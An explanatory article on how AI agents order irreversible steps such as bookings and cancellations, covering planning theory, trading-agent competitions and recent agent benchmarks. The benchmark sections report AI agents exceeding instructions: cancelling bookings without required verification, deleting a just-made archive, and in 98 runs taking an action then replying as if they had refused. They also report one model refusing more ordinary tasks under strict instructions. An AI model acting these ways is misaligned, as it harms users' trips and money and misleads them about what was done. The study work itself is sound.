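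The agent should look up the amounts and bookings again before reporting them, instead of relying on its memory of what it meant to do. *AGIBenchmark* checks this in the train task, where the itinerary has to match the actual bookings and the reported spending has to be right to within a cent. The report should also arrive while the user can still act on it, which means before six o'clock if the $700 seat is on hold until then.

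## How do planning programs deal with steps that cannot be undone?

An ordering rule gives a fixed sequence, but the best next step often depends on which earlier steps failed. Planning programs therefore look for the best action in every situation the agent could reach. Researchers have worked out how these programs should handle dead ends, and have run competitions between programs in a simulated travel market.

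### Working backwards

A Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the actions available in each state, the cost of each action, and the probability that it leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

Let *J*(*s*) be the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from state *s*. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, write as

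$$J(s)=\min_{a}\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J(s')\Big],$$

where *C*(*s*, *a*) is the cost of action *a* and *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the chance that it leads to state *s*′. The best action has the lowest total of its own cost and the expected cost of everything after it.

Suppose the user can drive to the event and needs only the $200 ticket, with a 0.6 chance of success, and the $150 hotel room, with a 0.8 chance. The complete trip is worth $600 to them, so missing it counts as a cost of $600. The program starts with the states closest to the end. If the agent already has the ticket, the expected cost from there is

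$$0.8\times150+0.2\times600=240.$$

If it has the room instead, the expected cost is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 600 = $360. The program can now compare the two ways to start:

$$\text{ticket first: } 0.6\,(200+240)+0.4\times600=504,$$
$$\text{room first: } 0.8\,(150+360)+0.2\times600=528.$$

Giving up at once costs $600, so the agent should try for the ticket first, as the simple ordering rule also recommends.

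The method also covers plans that change after a failure. Suppose a second hotel always has a room, at $400. An agent that already has a ticket should take that room if the cheaper hotel is full, because $400 is less than the $600 cost of missing the trip. This lowers the expected cost of the whole task to $480. But starting with the $400 room would cost $760 on average, which is worse than staying at home. Whether to buy the room therefore depends on the current state, which a policy can take into account but a fixed order can't.

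The difficulty is the number of states. If a trip has six parts, and each part is booked, sold out or available at one of ten prices, there are 12⁶ states, or about three million. Programs for larger tasks have to examine a sample of the possibilities or search only the promising ones.

### How bad is a dead end?

The standard theory assumes that the agent can always reach the goal eventually, which is false if the task has dead ends. If every action has a cost and the agent can't reach the goal, the expected cost is infinite. The usual method recalculates the costs until they stop changing, so in this case it never finishes.

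Kolobov and colleagues show that existing search methods need only small changes to handle avoidable dead ends, because the program scores these dead ends as worse and worse until it drops every plan that leads to them. But if every plan carries some risk of failure, as in the three-part trip, someone has to decide how bad failure is.

One choice is a finite penalty *D*. In the paper's example, a person remembers only on the day of a concert in another city that they have an expensive ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there, while a regular airline is much cheaper but has a connection they might miss. Kolobov and colleagues conclude that a rational agent would take the airline, because missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket. They later describe the penalty as the pleasure the agent gives up, which is a better measure because the traveller has paid for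 the ticket either way.

Charging the penalty only at dead ends has an odd result. Suppose missing an event costs the user $600, and a $20 waiting list offers a 1% chance of a free ticket. An agent that has to join the list expects to lose 20 + 0.99 × 600 = $614, so a slim chance looks worse than no chance at all. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent give up in any state and pay *D*:

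$$J(s)=\min\Big\{D,\ \min_{a}\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

The other choice is an infinite penalty. For climbers on Mount Everest, for example, every plan carries some risk of death, so every plan has an infinite expected cost and the program can't use expected cost to compare them. Instead, it finds the plans with the highest chance of reaching the goal, then picks the one with the lowest expected cost when it succeeds.

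Finite and infinite penalties can lead to different plans. In a small example from the paper, with its costs multiplied by 100, a traveller can take a $100 flight that arrives in time half the time or a $300 flight that always does. If the penalty is a finite amount *D*, equal to what the traveller would lose by missing the event, the $100 flight has an expected cost of $100 + 0.5*D*, so it is better if *D* is below $400. With an infinite penalty, the traveller takes the reliable flight even if it costs $30,000.

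A large enough finite penalty rules out any plan with less than the highest possible chance of success. Kolobov and colleagues argue that the two methods then lead to the same choices, but the choices can still differ when several plans have the same chance of success. In the three-part trip, all six orders succeed with probability 0.432 and cost $650 when they do, so an agent with an infinite penalty has no reason to prefer any of them. It might buy the flight first and lose $183.60 on average instead of $40.80. With any finite penalty high enough to make the trip worth attempting, the agent buys the ticket first, because money lost in failed attempts also counts.

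A finite penalty therefore suits bookings better, and it also makes plans easier to compute. On 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 produced plans that were best by both standards, and the program found them at least ten times faster than with an infinite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty in general, but for a trip it is what the trip is worth to the user.

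### When is an action reversible?

Classical planning leaves out chances and describes a state as a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and it adds some facts and deletes others. Taking action *a* in state *s* gives the new state

$$a[s]=(s\setminus \mathrm{del}(a))\cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action uniformly reversible in a set of states *S* if a single sequence of actions π always undoes it. For every state *s* in *S* where the agent can take *a*, it must then be able to carry out π, and

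$$\pi\big[a[s]\big]=s.$$

They call π a reverse plan, and their definition agrees with one that Eiter, Erdem and Faber gave in 2008.

Whether an action is reversible depends on *S*, the set of states considered. Suppose an agent signs a user up for an airline's newsletter to get a discount code. If the user wasn't a subscriber before, unsubscribing restores the earlier state. If they already were, signing up changed nothing, and unsubscribing cancels a subscription they already had. No single reverse plan works in both cases, so the action isn't reversible when *S* includes all states. It is reversible when *S* includes only states where the user isn't yet a subscriber, and the agent can check the user's subscription status with one read step before it acts.

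Finding a reverse plan can be hard. Deciding whether one exists that works in every state is NP-complete, even if the plan has to be reasonably short. The problem appears to be harder still when *S* is an arbitrary set described by a logical formula. Checking a proposed plan is much easier. If the plan is meant to work in every state, the program only has to simulate it from one starting state, which contains just the action's preconditions. A booking service could therefore save agents a lot of work by listing the reverse plan for each of its tools.

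A reversible action can't create a dead end if nobody else changes anything, because the agent can return to its earlier state. An irreversible action may still be harmless. A non-refundable ticket, for example, is a problem only if the rest of the trip falls through. The definition also doesn't distinguish degrees of irreversibility, so a room with a $20 cancellation fee counts as just as irreversible as one with no refund, unless the planner leaves money out of the state. For purchases, the definition works better as a first filter than as a way to choose an order.

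### Leaving the order open

While a least-commitment planning program builds a plan, it leaves steps unordered until something forces an order. It records which step supplies a fact that another step needs. For example, the hotel booking needs the arrival date from the flight booking, so the flight has to be booked first.

Conflicts between steps can also force an order. The τ-bench customer wants a different item and a new address, but the address can be changed only while the order is open, and changing the item closes it. A least-commitment planner detects this conflict and puts the address change first, which avoids the dead end that some language models reach.

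When a program that fixes the full sequence early discovers such a conflict, it may have to undo its choice and search through many other orders. A least-commitment planner just adds another ordering requirement.

However, this method only finds orders that work. The three parts of the trip can be done in any order, so the planner would leave all six orders open, although their expected values differ by up to $142.80. The agent needs prices and probabilities to choose among them. Leaving the order open does no harm during planning, but a seat may sell once the agent starts to wait.

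### A travel market for programs

The Trading Agent Competition tested programs on many of these problems at once. In each game, eight programs acted as travel agents, and each had eight clients who wanted to travel during the same five days. The programs had between nine and fifteen minutes, depending on the year, to buy what their clients needed in 28 separate markets:

- *Flights.* An airline sold unlimited seats at prices that changed every few seconds.
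- *Hotel rooms.* Two hotels each auctioned 16 rooms a night. The 16 highest bids won, and every winner paid the 16th-highest bid. From 2001, one randomly chosen auction closed each minute in the later part of the game.
- *Event tickets.* Each program started with some tickets and could trade them with the others.

Programs could not resell flights or rooms. A client needed flights both ways and a room in the same hotel every night, and a trip with one missing night was worth nothing. A complete trip was worth $1,000, minus $100 for each day that the arrival or departure was earlier or later than the client preferred, plus bonuses for the better hotel and for events. A program's score was the total value of its clients' trips minus what it spent.

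These rules create an exposure problem, the risk of winning some parts of a bundle and then failing to get the rest at a worthwhile price. Stone and colleagues illustrate it with a camera worth $50 alone and a flash worth $10 alone, which are worth $100 together. The flash comes up for sale first. The camera will later cost $40, $70 or $95, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

To find the right bid for the flash, the agent compares its best result with and without the flash at each camera price:

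| Camera price | Chance | Best result with the flash | Best result without it | Value of the flash |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $40 | 25% | $60 | $10 | $50 |
| $70 | 50% | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| $95 | 25% | $10 | $0 | $10 |

The flash's average value is $30, so the agent should bid $30. If it pays that much and the camera then costs $95, it is left with a flash worth $10 and has lost $20. The $30 bid already accounts for this risk but can't remove it. An auction that accepted a single bid for both items would remove it.

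### Waiting, but not too long

While ATTac-2000 waited to buy flights, it also kept its hotel options open by placing low bids on rooms it might not need, risking up to $40–50 for each type of room.

Waiting was also risky. In the preliminary games, the program started its main purchases 50 seconds before the end, and when the network was slow, it sometimes bought the flights but sent its final hotel bids too late. Twelve of its 88 preliminary scores were below 1,000 and seven were below zero, which Stone and colleagues attribute largely to this problem. They changed the program to measure how long a round of bidding took and to start buying when there was time for two more rounds, one more than it needed, as a safety margin.

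In the semi-finals and finals, the standard deviation of its scores fell from 1,600 to 443, although better hotel forecasts probably contributed to the drop. It averaged 3,398 points, against 3,283 for the runner-up, an early version of RoxyBot. Thirteen games are too few to show that this lead was more than luck.

Controlled experiments gave clearer results, but they tested a different part of the strategy. Stone and colleagues ran ATTac-2000 against copies of itself that ignored its forecasts of hotel prices. When four of these copies bid very high, they bought many rooms at extreme prices, so ATTac-2000 beat them by about 10,000 points on average. When only two did, its lead of 209 points was not statistically significant. All the versions bought their flights late, so the experiments don't show whether waiting helped.

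Its successor, ATTac-2001, had to weigh rising fares against the benefit of waiting. It estimated the cost of waiting by averaging the predicted fares one, two and three minutes ahead. By the end of the finals, the team had shortened this window to two minutes so that the program would wait longer.

ATTac-2001 averaged 3,622 points in the finals and narrowly lost to a program called livingagents, which averaged 3,670. According to *RoxyBot-06*, programs usually revised their bids as prices changed, but livingagents made its plan once, at the start. When the scores are adjusted for how easy each program's clients were to satisfy, ATTac-2001 leads by 60 points, so the finals don't clearly show whether waiting helps.

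### Planning with sampled prices

RoxyBot-06, the 2006 winner, planned for many possible futures at once. It simulated the hotel auctions repeatedly with randomly generated clients, and each simulation produced one set of possible prices. It then chose the bids that would do best on average across the whole sample:

$$\max_{x}\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\ \max_{y}\ \text{profit}(x,y,\text{prices}_k).$$

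Here *x* is the set of bids and purchases to make now, *y* is what the program buys later, and *S* is the number of simulated futures. The later purchases can differ between futures, but the current bids must be the same in all of them. The program therefore favours bids that leave it with good choices across many futures.

For flights, it used the prices seen so far to predict the lowest fare still to come, and bought only when the current fare was close to that prediction. It received new prices every few seconds and repeated the whole calculation throughout the game.

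Sampling can make an agent bid too little to complete a bundle. The program never bids more than the highest price in its sample, since that bid would win in every sampled future. If the predictions are accurate, the real price still has a 1/(*S* + 1) chance of being higher, which is 2% for each auction with 49 futures. An agent that needs rooms from all eight auctions would then have only about an 85% chance (0.98⁸) of bidding enough in every one. The designers reduced this risk by adding futures in which one item at a time reached its maximum price.

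Earlier evidence on sampling was mixed. Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2004), in *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, review experiments with three programs. RoxyBot and Walverine did better when they bid using average prices than when they used the full range. ATTac-2001 gained no overall advantage from using the full range. Wellman and colleagues suspect that the programs overvalued flexibility because their calculations assumed that they would know every price before making any later decision. In another experiment, however, an earlier RoxyBot did better when it used the full range to compare complete sets of bids, which is closer to what RoxyBot-06 does.

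RoxyBot-06's designers also tested its bidding method against six others, in 1,000 games where the programs' bids set the prices and 1,000 where a simulation set them. All the programs used the same price forecasts. The method did best in the first set of games and was among the best in the second. But the designers had given every program its flights in advance and closed all hotel auctions after one round. The results therefore support using the method to choose a set of bids, but the experiment didn't test when to buy a flight.

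In the 2006 finals, RoxyBot-06 and Walverine both scored 4,032 after rounding, and the winning margin over 165 games was 0.22 points. RoxyBot-06 played the first day with some of its forecasts set up incorrectly, so its result may understate its ability.

### Do unused rooms mean bad planning?

An unused hotel room looks like a stranded cost. The 2006 data include the average number of rooms each program bought and left unused in the 80 games of the last day:

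| Program | Rooms bought | Rooms unused | Hotel spending | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RoxyBot-06 | 15.99 | 2.24 | $1,102 | 4,179 |
| Walverine | 16.79 | 1.82 | $1,065 | 4,154 |
| WhiteDolphin | 23.21 | 9.48 | $882 | 4,130 |
| 006 | 13.68 | 0.49 | $1,031 | 4,010 |
| L-Agent | 14.89 | 1.89 | $987 | 3,999 |
| Mertacor | 18.44 | 4.86 | $902 | 3,951 |
| kin_agent | 15.05 | 0.00 | $1,185 | 3,862 |
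| UTTA | 9.39 | 0.48 | $786 | 2,618 |

WhiteDolphin left about 41% of its rooms unused and still came third. It paid an average of $38 per room, compared with $69 for RoxyBot-06 and $79 for kin_agent. Some of its unused rooms may have been a cheap way to keep open the option of changing its clients' dates later. Kin_agent used every room it bought but had the highest total costs and came seventh.

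A low count of unused rooms can also mean that a program avoided commitments. UTTA left few unused, but it also bought the fewest rooms and finished far behind the others.

These figures count rooms that a program bought as a cheap precaution together with rooms that became useless when another part of the trip failed. They also leave out the price of each unused room and the number of unused flights, which usually cost more than rooms. To measure stranded cost, the organisers would have had to link each unused purchase to the trip it was meant for.

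### How far ahead do language models commit?

Language models can also plan a whole task at once or stop to look again after a few steps. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) compared these approaches in two simple text games. In one, the model has to reach a coin in a nine-room building. It is told which room contains the coin but not how the rooms connect. In the other, it has to find a household object and move it to a different room.

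An "aggressive" agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal, and makes a new plan when the game rejects a move. A "conservative" agent uses only what it has observed to make a partial plan, such as a route into the next unexplored room, and then extends it. In some runs of the coin game, the aggressive agent also received statistics about the layouts, for example that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of cases. A hybrid agent started aggressively and became conservative after a set number of failures.

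Three models attempted 100 coin problems each: DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. When they wrote the plans themselves, they solved nearly every problem with either approach, but the costs differed. Averaged over the three models, the results per problem were:

| Approach | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.80 | 3.79 |
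| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Hybrid, with statistics | 1.05 | 2.87 |

Without statistics, guessing saved few calls and caused many failures. With statistics, the aggressive agents made about 42% fewer calls than the conservative ones but still failed far more often. Both differences were larger on the longest routes. In the household game, the two models that attempted all 100 problems showed a similar pattern. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, averaged 0.14 failures and 5.89 calls with the conservative approach, compared with 2.67 failures and 3.67 calls with the aggressive one.

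Caution, which here meant planning only from known facts, helped less when the models had to write a formal description of the problem for a separate planning program. In the household game, the conservative versions failed more often than the aggressive ones. In the coin game, most of DeepSeek-Flash's conservative failures happened because the model didn't update the agent's location, so the planning program worked from incorrect facts.

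The models also relied heavily on the statistics. Those that wrote formal descriptions often entered likely connections as certain, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes reasserted a likely connection after seeing that it didn't exist. The statistics were exact because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the test problems themselves. An agent that treats "this hotel usually has rooms" as a fact would take a bigger risk, because its statistics may be less accurate.

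A rejected move in these games changes nothing, so the failures measure wrong guesses rather than irreversible losses. The conservative agents made 1.84 more calls to the model per problem than the aggressive agents that had statistics, and had 1.49 fewer failures. As a rough estimate, caution is therefore worthwhile if avoiding a failure is worth more than about 1.2 calls. Avoiding a wrong click on a website may be worth less than that, but avoiding a mistaken booking of a non-refundable flight is worth far more. Huang and colleagues also recommend the conservative approach when failures are costly or irreversible, though they have not tested it on real purchases. The approach also depends on being able to check before acting, and a shopping agent may not learn whether a room is available until it tries to pay.

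## How well do current AI agents order such steps?

In the text games, a wrong guess led only to one rejected move. In other studies, agents made simulated cancellations, refunds and bookings, where a step taken too early can ruin the whole task. Agents sometimes act too early in these tests, but more often they carry on after finding a reason to stop, which a better order would not fix.

### Acting too early and failing to stop

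In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when not to act. They used language models to generate 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as booking travel, managing files and moving money. In each pair, one task is an ordinary request that the agent should carry out. The other changes one detail to introduce a problem, such as missing information, a broken tool or contradictory records, and the agent should refuse or ask the user.

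An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25% on average. About half of the pairs require the agent to change something, and the rest require it only to provide information. When the task involves a change, a program checks whether the agent took the critical step, and a language model judges whether the agent declines or asks a question in its final reply. When the task involves only information, the language model alone decides whether the agent was correct.

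The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more of the ordinary tasks than Claude Opus 4.7 (90.5% versus 76.5%) but held back on fewer of the faulty ones (65.4% versus 79.0%).

In one of the faulty tasks, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven of the 17 models cancelled the flight and only then pointed out the contradiction, which left the user without a flight. The contradiction was in the request, so the agents could have found it without using any tools. This is worse than the usual ordering mistake of cancelling before securing a new seat, because no available seat could have met both instructions.

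In another task that Liu and colleagues describe, the user told the agent not to cancel a booking unless it could first verify the traveller, but the verification tool always returned an error. Of seven models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 retried the tool and then stopped, while the other five cancelled the booking. Among them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the verification, Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the account and treated that as verification, and GPT-5.5 cancelled after five errors in a row. In a third task, Gemini 3 Flash archived a file as requested and then followed an instruction to delete everything in the folder, including the archive it had just made.

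These cases are striking, but acting before looking was rare in the tasks where the problem came to light only during the work. For 1,637 runs of such tasks, Liu and colleagues found the moment at which the agent could first have seen the problem and compared it with what the agent did:

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Share of failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Held back correctly | 62.6% | |
| Saw the problem and carried on | 27.6% | 74% |
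| Never came across the problem | 8.6% | 23% |
| Acted before it could see the problem | 1.2% | 3% |

Only the last row is strictly about order. The row above it may include agents that skipped a look-up they should have made first, so ordering could account for up to about a quarter of the failures. In the other three quarters, the agent had already looked up the information it needed. The table leaves out the flight cancellation because the agent could see that problem from the start.

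Agents were also no more careful when a task called for a change than when it called only for information. In pairs where a model had completed the ordinary task, it correctly held back on 57.2% of the faulty tasks that called for a change and 58.6% of those that called only for information. In 98 runs, the agent took the critical step and then replied as if it had refused. A user who believes such a reply has no reason to check the booking or reverse the payment while there is still time.

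Instructions to be careful helped some models and harmed another. Liu and colleagues tried a mild instruction, which allowed the agent to ask or decline, and a strict one, which required it to check for contradictions before acting and to stop if it found any:

| Model | Pairs passed, no added instruction | Mild instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 55.6% | 62.9% |
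| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 55.5% | 51.2% |

With the strict instruction, Gemini 3 Flash did better than any model did without one. But the researchers wrote that instruction knowing which kinds of problem the test contained, so a company that doesn't know what will go wrong should expect a smaller gain.

An instruction can make an agent more willing to stop without making it better at telling when to stop. Liu and colleagues separate the two with a measure from signal detection theory,

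$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where *H* is the share of faulty tasks on which the agent holds back, *F* is the share of ordinary tasks on which it holds back, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. An agent that holds back equally often on both kinds of task has a *d*′ of zero. The strict instruction raised *d*′ from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash but only from 1.73 to 1.77 for Claude Opus 4.7. The Claude model mostly became more reluctant. It held back on 40.7% of the ordinary tasks, up from 18.8%.

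The newest models in this test were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their makers have since replaced all three, and it's hard to predict from these results how the successors would do. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 74% to 87%, but the share of faulty tasks handled correctly fell from 70% to 61%. Liu and colleagues report that restraint improved in the Claude and Gemini families, but they compared small models with large ones, so the difference may come from size rather than progress over time.

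### Where order matters in customer-service tests

The shop's once-only rule for changing an order is one of several ways in which τ-bench makes order matter. Its successor, τ²-bench, keeps the shop and the airline and adds a telecom help desk, where the customer can take actions too. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, examined the shop and airline tasks in τ²-bench and found several kinds of dependence between steps:

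- *One step rules out another.* After the agent cancels a pending order, it can no longer change the address, the items or the payment method.
- *Two changes to one reservation need a particular order.* The customer may want an upgrade followed by a cancellation, for example.
- *Payments come first.* The agent has to apply a gift card or travel certificate before it makes the change the customer wants.
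- *One step depends on another's result.* The customer wants an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise, so the agent has to know about the stock before it does either.

Some of these tasks were hard for an ordinary agent. Chen and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as passed if the agent succeeded at least three times. In the airline tasks, the agent passed 2 of the 5 that needed two changes to one reservation and none of the 3 in which payments had to come first. In the shop tasks, it passed 8 of the 15 that combined several orders or write steps. These groups are small, and an agent can also fail a task by choosing the wrong item or card, even if it gets the order right.

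Many conflicts appear only after the conversation has started. A customer may ask the agent to use "my default address", which the agent can't do until it has looked up the account, or may change the payment method just as the agent is about to complete an exchange. An agent that settles the order of all its steps after the first message would miss these conflicts.

Both benchmarks grade the final result, not the steps taken to reach it. An agent that cancels a flight before looking for a free seat can end up with the same records as one that checked first, so both pass, although the first risked the customer's trip. A pass rate on these benchmarks therefore shows how often bad ordering caused a failure in the simulation, but not how often an agent took an unnecessary risk.

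The answer keys also contained ordering mistakes. Cuadron and colleagues checked every task in τ-bench by hand. One airline answer had the agent cancel a reservation before confirming that the customer was eligible and had agreed. Another listed only one sequence for three changes, although the airline's rules allowed three sequences. They estimate that inconsistencies of all kinds had capped scores at about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. In 2025 they wrote that τ²-bench had inherited the problems. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions were too vague. For example, a customer would ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account had two.

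### Checking before each write step

Write steps cause most of the damage but are rare enough that an agent can check every one. SABER, which Cuadron and colleagues built after finding this pattern, restates each write step in plain language and asks the user to confirm it before the agent acts. It also repeats the relevant rules at that moment, because models tend to lose track of them in long conversations. To keep the conversation short, it removes parts that no longer matter, including the messages added by the confirmations.

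They tested three 2025 models with and without SABER, on the original tasks and on the versions they had corrected:

| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline, original | 49.3% → 63.3% | 45.3% → 62.6% | 51.3% → 56.0% |
| Shop, original | 64.3% → 71.6% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 73.3% → 78.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
| Shop, corrected | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

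SABER raised scores in ten of the twelve comparisons and slightly lowered them in the other two. But for GPT-5 on the airline tasks, correcting the tasks raised the score from 45.3% to 78.9%, far more than SABER did. On the corrected tasks, SABER raised GPT-5's score by only about three points. Much of GPT-5's apparent bad behaviour in the original test was probably due to faults in the test.

The gains from SABER's reminders and confirmations don't always add up. With Qwen3-Thinking on the corrected airline tasks, each alone raised the score by about 10 points, and the two together raised it by about 20. On the shop tasks, each alone brought the score to about 81%, but the two together brought it to only 78%. The confirmations came from a simulated customer that answers every question, no matter how many the agent asks.

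Chen and colleagues apply extra checks only to complex requests. A short prompt first classifies each conversation as simple or complex. Once a conversation is classified as complex, it stays so until it ends, and the model must reconsider each write step before taking it. It checks whether all the customer's requests can still succeed, whether the step could block a later one, and whether it has the right details. It can then go ahead, correct the step, ask the customer or drop the step.

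They compared this method with the ordinary agent on 114 shop tasks. They also singled out 61 tasks in which the customer's wishes, the shop's rules and the write steps could conflict. Subtracting those from the total gives the results for the 53 routine tasks:

| Simulated customer and agent | Conflict tasks passed (of 61) | Routine tasks passed (of 53) | All tasks passed (of 114) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
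| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 | 67 → 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT 5.5 | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 | 96 → 89 |
| Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 | 89 → 93 |

Results on the conflict tasks improved in all three set-ups, but with ChatGPT 5.5 the agent passed 12 fewer routine tasks. Chen and colleagues say that routine tasks can dilute or mask the method's benefit, but dilution can only shrink an overall gain, not turn it into a loss.

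The loss is puzzling because the method should have barely affected the routine tasks. Chen and colleagues report that every task the method classed as complex was one of the 61 conflict tasks, though they examined the sorting in detail only for the first set-up. The sorting may have worked differently with ChatGPT 5.5. If it didn't, results can differ by 12 tasks between sets of runs by chance, and gains of four to eight tasks could be chance too. The researchers also used the ordinary agent's runs both to choose the conflict tasks and as the baseline, so the 61 may include too many tasks on which that agent happened to do badly.

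The pass rates combine better ordering with other corrections, such as finding the right address, so they don't show how much reconsidering before a write step improves ordering. It is still a sensible precaution, particularly if the step could block another one, and it adds little overhead when used sparingly. In the first set-up, only 29 of 456 runs involved a conversation that counted as complex.

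### Rules that software enforces

A model that checks its own steps can repeat its mistake. Some rules about order are simple enough for ordinary software to enforce. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, give an example from the airline in τ²-bench, whose agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer hasn't already flown any of its flights. They write the rule as

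$$\forall c\in \text{Cancel}\;\;\exists c'\in \text{FlownCheck}:\quad c'\prec c,\quad \text{res}(c')=\text{res}(c),\quad \text{unflown}(c')=\text{true}.$$

The agent may cancel a reservation only after a check on that reservation has found that no flight has been used. The software records everything the agent does and blocks a cancellation if the record contains no such check.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called Agent-C. Developers write rules with terms such as "before" and "after", and a logic solver checks each proposed step against them while the model is still producing it. For example, the shop's agent can open an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. If a step breaks a rule, the model has to produce a different step.

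With Agent-C, no agent broke any of the encoded rules of τ-bench. It did less to help agents finish their tasks:

| Model and setting | Runs that kept the rules | Runs that kept the rules and completed the task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

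In the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of its runs without Agent-C. Agent-C prevented all of these violations but raised the share of successful runs by only 1.5 percentage points. Blocking a wrong step protects the customer, but the agent still has to find the right one.

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, tries to solve this by checking a complete plan before the agent acts. The model writes its plan as a chart of steps, with a condition on each branch. A program tests whether every step has the inputs it needs, whether the plan could get stuck partway, and whether any path through it would break a rule. If the plan fails, the model gets an explanation and up to eight chances to repair the plan. In one example, the model plans to look up a reservation, check that the customer booked it less than 24 hours ago, and cancel it. The program rejects the plan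 because no step checks whether the customer has already flown.

The agent then follows the plan, and a second program blocks any step that would break a rule. The agent can look at the remaining steps of the plan to find another way forward.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks, made up of the airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which tests long jobs such as managing files. With Soteria, none of the agents broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of the shop tasks, compared with 46.5%. The blocking program seems to have mattered more than the check on the plan. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 32% of the airline tasks with an unchecked plan. Checking the plan did not change this, reusing verified plans for common procedures raised it to 38%, and adding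 the blocking program raised it to 62%.

The perfect record of rule-keeping deserves less weight than the higher success rates, because the same encoded rules decide which steps the software blocks and which runs count as violations. Any step the software allows is therefore counted as compliant. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. If a company leaves out a rule, an agent could break it every day without the violations appearing in such figures.

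Soteria also costs more in conversations, because the agent makes a new plan each time the customer writes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43. But the same model completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks without safeguards and only 18.6% with Soteria. In many of the tasks it completed without safeguards, the model broke a rule, for example by not reading a file back after changing it. Whether the lower completion rate is acceptable depends on how much those rules matter to the user.

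Rules like these limit which sequences of steps the agent may use but don't identify the best one. In the shop's once-only example, changing the item before the address breaks no rule, so a program that checks one step at a time would allow it. A check on the whole plan could catch the problem, but only if the plan includes both changes and someone has recorded that changing the item closes the order to further changes. As with a least-commitment planner, the agent still has to compare prices and probabilities to choose among the remaining sequences.

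### Two hundred days of commitments

A customer-service conversation tests a few commitments at a time. In *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), agents instead run a simulated business in Beijing for 200 days, renting out tents, sleeping bags and picnic equipment. *OutfitterBench* also tests newer models than the other studies in this section, including GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Newer versions have since replaced most of the models in those studies.

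The shop gets about 1,100 advance booking requests each season, plus walk-in customers. The agent decides which bookings to accept, sets prices, buys and sells equipment, and limits how much of it walk-in customers can take. Returned equipment needs cleaning and isn't available again until the next day at the earliest. The simulation confirms bookings without checking whether the equipment will be available, so the agent has to track availability itself. It starts each day in a fresh session, with only the shop's records and its own notes.

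Huang and colleagues ran seven models once in each of two simulated worlds, which had different customers and events. They compared them with Calendar, a simple program with fixed products, prices and rules. Calendar accepts a booking only if the rent exceeds the cleaning cost and the booking doesn't conflict with any earlier one. The average results over both worlds, with money in Chinese yuan, were:

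| Manager | Value added | Bookings served | Bookings kept | Compensation paid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | +2,557 | 253.5 | 95.9% | 241 |
| Calendar (fixed rule) | +1,120 | 156.5 | 91.7% | 263 |
| GPT 6 Luna | +947 | 206.5 | 93.8% | 229 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | +736 | 263.0 | 84.6% | 803 |
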